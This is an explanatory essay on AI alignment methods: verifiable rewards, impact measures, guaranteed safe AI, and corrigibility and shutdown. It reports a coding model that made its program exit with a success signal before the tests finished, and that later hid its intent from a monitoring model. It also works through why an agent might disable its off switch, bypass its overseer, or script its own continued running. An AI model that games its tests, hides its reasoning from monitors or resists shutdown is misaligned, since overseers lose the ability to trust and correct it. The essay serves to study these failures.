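Board games remove people most completely. When AlphaZero played Go against itself, the rules decided who won, and Irving and colleagues describe this as a debate in which those rules replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good. But a second copy can reply with a countermove, the first can answer that, and anyone can count the score at the end of the game.

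Self-play also provides suitable training material. Each copy faces an opponent of about its own strength, so the games get harder as the system improves, and no one has to supply examples of good play. The system can become far better than any person because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its moves.

Go is unusual because a player who wins under the rules has done everything the game requires, however strange the moves looked. The boat in CoastRunners also scored highly under the rules, but its designers wanted it to race. Most useful work is closer to the boat race, because people want something from it that the scoring program doesn't measure.

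### Tests, exact answers and proofs as rewards

Developers now widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to apply this approach to language models. The model writes a response, a program checks it, and the reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The training step can otherwise be the same as in RLHF. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason this way without human ratings.

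How much the reward guarantees about an answer depends on what the program checks. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward. For software, the program usually runs unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing these tests shows that the code works on those inputs but may be little evidence that it works on others.

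Formal proofs offer the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a statement and a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true unless Lean has a bug or someone added a false assumption.

Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, learning from each proof that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, though AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows.

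People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A bad translation does little harm during training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof and the model can learn from it. In the contest, a bad translation would have meant that the model solved a different problem. Lean can't detect this error because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against what the problem's author meant.

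A verifiable reward also gives all passing responses the same score. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model solves the problem properly in 0.1 percent of attempts, and in another 1 percent it writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both kinds of response get a reward of 1, so under the formula for the best RLHF policy, optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With β = 0.1, the best policy passes the tests more than 99 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent, but about ten in every eleven passing responses are still cheats, as they were before training.

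Real training only approximates this policy, and it may favour whichever kind of response the model finds first. Still, the calculation suggests that gaming will be worst on difficult tasks, where honest solutions are rare and people most want help.

### What a verifier leaves unchecked

If the tests for a sorting function check only that the output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. The programmer can fix this by also checking that the output contains the same items as the input. If the tests use the same five lists every time, a function that has memorised the five answers will pass. The tests should instead draw new lists at random after the model has submitted its code, for the same reason that Freivalds' algorithm has to keep its vectors secret. But no number of random lists would expose the function that returns an empty list if the tests still checked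 only the order of the output.

Tests can also fail good work. A test might require a particular error message that the task description never mentioned, and training would then penalise a correct program. Over many tasks, the model would learn to predict what the tests require, which isn't always what the user wants.

An agent that can run commands may be able to interfere with the tests that check its work. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned to do this while training on programming tasks. In some cases it made the program exit with a signal of success before all the tests had run. The cheating was often obvious from the model's written reasoning, and a weaker language model that read this reasoning caught much of it.

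The researchers then added the weaker model's verdict to the reward. This helped at first, but with enough training the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Adding the verdict had also reintroduced a judge that had learned from human writing, and the model learned to evade it.

Designers can make interference harder without such a judge. Shu and colleagues ran their verifiers on a separate server, which the models could reach only by sending messages. They also recorded everything each agent did and counted a success only if the agent had kept to its limits on time and tools. This checks the process, but only against rules that someone thought to write down.

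Even when a reward doesn't depend on human judgment, a bad one can cause damage beyond technical work. In Anthropic's 2025 work, models that gamed their coding rewards also misbehaved in other settings.

Training with a verifier can also make a model's reasoning harder to follow, even when the model doesn't cheat. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model only to give correct final answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to judge the solutions and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

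This complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits. The model had never been trained to impress people, yet the contractors became less accurate at judging its work. Even a fully independent audit can be of little use if the auditors can't follow what they are reading.

Kirchner and colleagues' checker restored much of the clarity, but partly because it had learned from human-written mathematics. It contained some information about how people set out an argument, and the prover had to adapt to it. Nobody has a fixed program that recognises clear reasoning in general, so designers who want clear reasoning have to bring back some kind of human model or confine the system to formal proofs.

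A formal proof settles whether a result is correct, but not whether it was worth having. For the transit system, a program could confirm that no two trains ever occupy the same stretch of track and that the plan stays within its budget, and it could compare average journey times. But if faster journeys mean fewer stops, some passengers will have to walk further, and the program can weigh faster journeys against longer walks only after somebody has decided how much each is worth.

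## Specifying safe behaviour without human preferences

A program can check a transit plan for collisions and cost, but people still have to say what they want from the plan. Some researchers have tried to specify only what a system must not do or disturb. If a system could do its task and leave everything else roughly as it was, its designers wouldn't have to write down everything that people value.

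A reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out, so a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk round a vase. Its designers could add penalties for broken vases, scratched floors and frightened cats, but they would never finish the list. An impact measure replaces the list with a single penalty based on how much the agent changes its surroundings or what can be achieved in them.

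### Measuring impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − λ d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state that designers compare it with. The function d measures how far apart they are, and λ is the penalty weight.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action makes that impossible and brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

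d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, so that reversible changes also cost something.

Suppose a room contains many vases, each either intact or broken. Breaking one puts half of the combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, but breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001, because by then almost every combination is already out of reach.

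Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost opportunities in terms of goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't need to have anything to do with the task. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could expect if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent maximises

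R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the idea that many goals depend on the same things. An agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals can therefore probably still pursue the one its designers should have given it, which lets them correct their mistake. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent can't benefit from avoiding shutdown.

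In a small example that ignores the scaling, walking through the vase gives a reward of 10 and changes the auxiliary values by 5. Going round it gives 8 and changes them by 0.5. Doing nothing gives 0 and leaves them unchanged.

| Penalty weight λ | Break the vase (10 − 5λ) | Go round (8 − 0.5λ) | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **9** | 7.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | **7.5** | 0 |
| 20 | −90 | −2 | **0** |

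The agent breaks the vase if λ is below 2/4.5, or about 0.44. Between 0.44 and 16 it goes round the vase, and above 16 it stays where it is. This safe range is wide only because there is a way round. If the vase blocks the only route, the agent breaks it whenever λ is below 2.

### Choosing a baseline

A bad baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. They scored each agent from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the ideal behaviour.

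The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. With relative reachability or AUP measured from the starting state, it scored 0.

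Designers could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer then eats in both cases, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

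Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just placed on the belt is still intact. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing further, both with and without its last action. With this correction, relative reachability and AUP avoided the bad behaviour in both of these gridworlds and in a third, where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner.

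Turner and colleagues didn't tell their agents what counted as a side effect. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough in one gridworld. They also found a real example of the agent that stays where it is. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. This made the penalty equal to the scale, which left a reward of 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

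These worlds were tiny, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test. It stated that impact measures needed more research before designers could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

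### How human values come back in

The formulas for these penalties don't refer to people, but designers have to make several choices that depend on what people want, most clearly the penalty weight. For each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score. That score represented the designer's true preferences, and nobody has one like it outside a simulation.

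Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the vase example, because the agent's first useful action is to go round the vase. But if the vase blocks the only route, designers who keep lowering the weight will eventually get a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. If the omelette also has a reward of 10 and an impact of 5, the arithmetic is the same as for the blocked route. Choosing the right weight therefore requires knowing that people care about vases and expect to break eggs.

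*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that automatically adjusts the weight to keep the rate of undesirable outcomes near a target. Someone still has to choose the target and define which outcomes are undesirable.

The auxiliary goals also contain hidden judgments. Random goals weight every difference between states equally, so the result depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description tracked every grain of sand on a beach, walking across the beach might count for more than injuring someone on it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring back the reward model.

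Even doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, so someone has to decide what normal behaviour is for each task.

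### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can also do harm without changing anything physical. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes to what people know or believe that a system's objective doesn't specify. A robot that moves someone's belongings may leave them with a false belief about where to look. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob's virtual assistant correctly tells him that the mall is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and becomes infected.

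One approach adapts a method for avoiding physical side effects. When the robot finishes its task, it gets an extra reward proportional to E[V(h, s)]. V(h, s) is the total reward a person can expect if the robot leaves the world in state s and the person has observed h. The expectation E averages over what the person might want and how they might act.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. A person who can't see inside closed cupboards then comes in for utensils or dishes. An ordinary robot put everything in one cupboard to save time, so a person looking for dishes needed 7 extra steps, and a person who would check only one cupboard never found them. With the extra reward, the robot took 4 more steps to put everything back where the person expected it. In two further tests, it walked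 round a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over, and closed a cupboard so that the person wouldn't find and eat expired food.

Relative reachability without discounting would not penalize the misplaced dishes, since the robot could carry them back. But these experiments don't show that the robot needs a model of the person's mind. A robot that left the kitchen as it found it would have done no harm in any of them.

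Bob's case is harder because the assistant changes almost nothing except what Bob believes, and the harm depends on what he does next. A penalty on every change to his beliefs would stop the assistant from telling him anything. To distinguish useful from harmful news, the assistant has to predict how Bob will interpret it and act on it, so it needs a human model.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. For real use, they suggest a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which would need a behavioural model. In an earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, they suggest that the robot could simulate the person instead, but the robot would still need a set of likely human goals. The method also can't penalise false beliefs directly, so the robot has no reason to avoid causing one that never reduces the person's reward.

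### Proofs and probabilities of harm

Another approach is to state what a system must never do and prove that it won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general version. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

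Suppose an AI system controls a large battery connected to a power line that can safely carry 100 megawatts. According to the world model, customers on the line never use more than 90 megawatts. If the controller never charges the battery at more than 8 megawatts, the line never carries more than 98, which proves that the system meets the specification. But if a heatwave raises demand to 95 megawatts, the line may carry 103. The proof is still correct, but it depends on the world model's assumption that demand never exceeds 90 megawatts.

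This example involves people in two ways. The 90-megawatt limit is a prediction about when they cook, heat their homes and charge their cars, so the world model contains a simple human model. The specification also involves people, though less obviously. Engineers already agree that an overloaded line is bad and can state the limit in megawatts. But if there isn't enough power for everyone, the specification must also determine whether the controller cuts off a factory or a residential street, and that choice can't be derived from physics.

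In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach. The original plan was to demonstrate them in particular applications, such as balancing an electricity grid. It is much easier to settle who defines harm in a narrow application, where regulators and engineers have often spent decades developing rules, than for a general assistant, which has no such rules.

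*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that is meant to deal with harms nobody has listed. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. When another AI system proposed an action, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and developers could block it if the estimate was above a threshold.

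Someone still has to define "harm". Suppose a transit system proposes closing a bus stop, which would make an elderly resident walk 400 metres further. The probability of harm is close to 1 if inconvenience counts, and much lower if only injury does. Developers could give Scientist AI a precise definition, which would be a specification like any other. If they left the word undefined, the model would have to predict what people mean by it. Setting the threshold also involves a value judgment, much like setting the penalty weight in an impact measure.

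Scientist AI would therefore contain a detailed model of humans. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system without goals would have no reason to use this knowledge against anyone. Their answer to the worry about manipulation differs from Kumar and Garrabrant's because it would remove the system's motive to manipulate people rather than its knowledge of them.

### Removing the incentive

Designers can sometimes remove a particular motive from an agent without removing all its goals. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what they should be like. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer tries to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing those beliefs, without having to decide which beliefs are good.

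The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is its total reward and Z_ā is the state that the delicate part of the world would have been in under some default action ā. In this calculation, the agent's choice can't affect the delicate part, so the agent gets no credit for changing it.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay where they are, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

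This only makes the agent safe if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can show a system is unstable by finding one bad case, but proving stability is an open problem.

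Designers also have to know which parts of the world affect which others, a limit that *Agent Incentives* (2021) acknowledges for this kind of causal analysis. And they have to decide which parts are delicate. In the recommendation experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build users' loyalty, assuming that winning loyalty through good service is fine. That assumption is a judgment about people, though a much smaller one than deciding what everyone should prefer.

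Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the incentive to gain power over the outside world. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. The agent cares only about its reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. The agent can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when it can no longer gain by doing so.

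The agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, and persuade the operator to have someone alter that number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour explanations that need little memory during an episode, on the assumption that explanations involving the outside world need more. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will probably lose interest in outside power eventually. The proof doesn't cover the period before that, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

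This design also depends on human models, because the agent must predict what the operator will reward and learns partly by letting a human mentor choose its actions. For simple tasks, a program could replace the operator. Cohen and colleagues describe the operator as a way to extend the range of tasks, not as a safety measure. A person can reward a good research proposal, which no program can recognise, but the agent then has an incentive to write a convincing proposal whether or not it is correct. They argue that operators can safely work on this problem by trial and error if the agent has no ambitions in the outside world. For example, operators could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

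### Safety without usefulness

Cohen and colleagues' design relies on the sealed room for safety and on the person for much of its usefulness. Rohin Shah saw the same division in methods that avoid human models generally. In response to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, he argued that impact measures, sealed systems and safely interruptible agents seem not to need human models only because their designers argue for their safety and not their usefulness.

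Shah's argument starts with the enormous number of ways an AI system could behave. To get the behaviour they want, people have to give the system information, which he counts in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so it takes about 20 bits to pick out one behaviour from a million. A general preference for low impact provides only a few bits. It counts against many destructive plans, but it doesn't show which of the harmless ones people want.

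The system also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah worried that an impact measure strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce a system that never does anything. Such a system would treat a small amount of information as if it determined the whole choice. In the vase example, this happens when λ is above 16.

Shah concluded that the most useful systems will get the most information about what people want, interpret it correctly and handle the remaining uncertainty sensibly. But a system that knows this much about what people want can model them, even if nobody deliberately built a human model into it. Avoiding human models therefore limits how useful a system can be. Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the far more capable assistant in the film *Her*. He thought developers could probably build systems without human models, but doubted that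 they would accept the loss of performance unless there was strong global coordination or one developer was far ahead.

He allowed one possible exception, for AI tools with formal specifications, though he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit too. The exception matters for narrow tasks such as sorting. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so specifying one arrangement takes about 22 bits of information. A designer can supply those bits by asking for the numbers in increasing order. This instruction works for any list of numbers and contains almost no information about people.

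There are also 3,628,800 ways to seat ten guests along one side of a table, so choosing one again takes about 22 bits. But no short rule gives the right answer, because the host has to know who has recently divorced, who is hard of hearing and who will talk about politics. A system that knew none of this could seat the guests alphabetically without physically hurting anyone, but the dinner would probably be worse.

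The number of bits needed to choose a behaviour can differ from the number of bits needed about people. Shah's argument is strong when the two are close, as they are for the dinner and for most of what people would ask of a general assistant, but weak when a short specification determines the answer, as with sorting or proving a given theorem. For the many tasks in between, much depends on how far people can turn a vague request into a specification.

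### Learning from the state of the world

Shah was more enthusiastic about learning preferences from the state of the world, an idea he had developed with Krasheninnikov, Alexander, Abbeel and Dragan in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have usually acted in a place for a long time before a robot arrives, so the state they have left it in is evidence of what they want.

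Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy room and thinks it equally likely that people care about the vase or don't. If they don't care, each person who crosses the room has a 10 percent chance of breaking it. If they do, the chance is 0.1 percent. The vase's chance of surviving 20 crossings is then about 12 percent if people don't care about it and 98 percent if they do. After 20 crossings, finding the vase intact should make the robot about 89 percent sure that people care about it, even though the robot has never seen anyone walk round it.

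This evidence can also show which large effects people want. Eggshells in the kitchen bin suggest that people are willing to break eggs, which an impact measure can't express. The robot uses the evidence to update its probabilities rather than treating it as conclusive, and Shah thought this was a better way to interpret limited information.

Turner and colleagues point out that the method assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the world that the designer has chosen. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to cause interference in changing surroundings, because it assumes people have already arranged things as they like them. The robot also needs a model of human behaviour. Unwashed dishes may be there because someone wants them there or because nobody has had time to wash up, and the robot can't tell which without knowing something about how people live.

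## Accepting shutdown and correction with and without a model of the overseer

A robot that guesses what people want from an intact vase will sometimes be wrong, and a specification will sometimes leave out something important, so people need to be able to stop the system and change it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) describes an agent that would let them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the conditions for such an agent. The agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

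Most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue them once it is off. One remedy is to give the agent a model of the overseer, so that it treats a decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Another is to change the agent's goals or training so that it has nothing to gain by staying on.

### Deferring to someone who knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass the off switch and act, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

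Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that maximizes only U, with no separate rule about obedience, therefore does best by leaving the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero, so the reasoning is the same as for a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

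Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. With e = 0.5, the overseer's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 1. A robot that expects random power loss, for example from lightning, likewise has no reason to wait for it.

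If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the robot thinks the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At p = 0.6 the robot defers to an overseer who errs less than 40 percent of the time, but at p = 0.95 the limit is 5 percent.

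The robot's model of the overseer here consists of a belief about one number, U, and an estimate of how often the overseer gets the sign of U wrong. This model contains far less than a reward model does, but the robot's willingness to be switched off depends entirely on it. The robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

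They also studied a Boltzmann-rational overseer and assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### What happens when the robot stops learning

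Eliezer Yudkowsky called the best-known objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from the overseer, it learns almost nothing new from a press of the switch. This does little harm if its conclusions are right. But if its designers left the true reward function out of the set it considers, it may become confident in a wrong one, and it will then ignore the switch when people need to stop it.

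Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that U is +10 and thinks the overseer errs 10 percent of the time. After a press, it would still put the chance that the action is good at about 68 percent and value acting at about 3.6, so it would think the overseer had probably made a mistake. Because the robot foresees this, it has a reason to disable the switch beforehand. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply, the robot can't tell from the press alone whether the action is bad or the person is confused.

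Thorstad, who doubts that catastrophic shutdown failures are as likely as many researchers think, replies that a request to shut down should change an agent's beliefs about disasters in particular. The arithmetic can support him. Suppose the action gains 10 but has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. It is worth about 5 before the overseer presses the button. If the same overseer then presses it, the chance of disaster rises to about 4 percent and the action is worth about −34, so the robot accepts shutdown. This works if the robot counts the disaster as a loss. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects it not to must defend that assumption, since an agent can fail to do everything people want without being indifferent to catastrophe.

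*Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives two other reasons for doubt. The robot may not value information in the way the theorem requires, because some rules for deciding under uncertainty allow an agent to turn down free information. Even a robot that does value it may not be certain that the human's choice will reveal what the human prefers.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

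| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant then bypasses a perfectly rational person because doing so serves that person's interests.

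Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without making the expected outcome worse if the person observes everything relevant that the assistant observes. They also found cases where telling the person more, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less. Allowing limited communication between the two could have the same effect. To predict when such an assistant will accept shutdown, designers need to know what the person can see as well as what they want and how often they err.

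### Paying the agent for being switched off

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues developed further, needs none of these estimates. Let V be the task reward that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, S the reward it expects after a press, and q the probability of a press. The agent ordinarily expects (1 − q)V + qS. Since V is usually larger than S, it gains by making q smaller. The designers therefore add a compensating reward of V − S after a press:

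(1 − q)V + q(S + V − S) = V

The result no longer depends on q, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. It doesn't matter how competent the overseer is or why they press the button. The agent may still need to predict people to do its task, but it doesn't need a model of them to be indifferent to the button.

The same equation shows a problem: an agent that gains nothing by changing q won't use any resources to repair a broken button. It would also take the button's wiring if that helped with its task. Comparing their game with Soares and colleagues' work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this kind of robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

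S has also disappeared from the result, so the agent ignores how its plans will turn out if someone stops it. Suppose a forklift can move a load by a fast route worth 10 or a slow route worth 9. If someone stops it on the fast route, the load will block a fire exit. The forklift takes the fast route even if someone will almost certainly stop it, because the compensation covers whatever it loses by being stopped. To fix this, the designers would have to specify separately what a safe shutdown looks like.

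### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility (2016) addresses the problem that an agent may learn during training to avoid being interrupted, even though nobody wants it to. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it indoors. Suppose outside work earns 8 an hour and inside work earns 5, but rain stops the outside work half the time. Outside work then earns 4 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside, where it won't be interrupted.

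Some learning algorithms avoid this bias. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over everything the robot could do next, whatever it actually does. If a person then forces it to go indoors, this doesn't reduce the value it assigns to having gone outside. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the next action the robot really takes, including a forced one, so it does learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify it.

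They prove that such an agent eventually learns to behave as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it, provided it keeps exploring and people sometimes let it carry on. The proof assumes that people can always override the agent's next action. It doesn't show that the agent will keep its switch working, or that it will behave well before it has finished learning. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds that neither this method nor utility indifference ensures that an agent is honest, or that the agents it builds will also accept shutdown.

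Safe interruptibility also discards information about what people want. If they bring the robot in because rain ruins the boxes, a robot in the off-switch game would learn from the interruption, but a safely interruptible one goes out into the rain again unless its reward function already penalises wet boxes.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about why shutdown is difficult. It covers agents that satisfy several common conditions of rational choice and care about tampering with a shutdown button only for its outcomes. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

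Thorstad objects that this describes what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked.

Thornley's own solution is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. They satisfy a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown. Suppose an agent can deliver a report scoring 3 or 5 if it shuts down early, and one scoring 7 or 9 if it shuts down late. A POST agent never picks the 3 or the 7, but it chooses randomly between the 5 and the 9. Raising the 5 to 6 wouldn't make it favour early shutdown, whereas under utility indifference any small advantage would determine its choice.

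Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, a POST agent will also be neutral, meaning that it never accepts lower scores to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose an agent has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It could write a script to keep itself running, which would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but the effort would lower both scores by 2. Its expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary agent would write the script. A neutral agent wouldn't, because its score would be lower whichever shutdown time occurred.

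The training method, called DReST, runs the agent many times in situations that look identical to it. In run i, the reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the run length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, and the power of λ penalises repetition. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always chose the shorter one would receive about a fifth of the normal reward on its 32nd run. Because the agent can't tell the runs apart, its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random.

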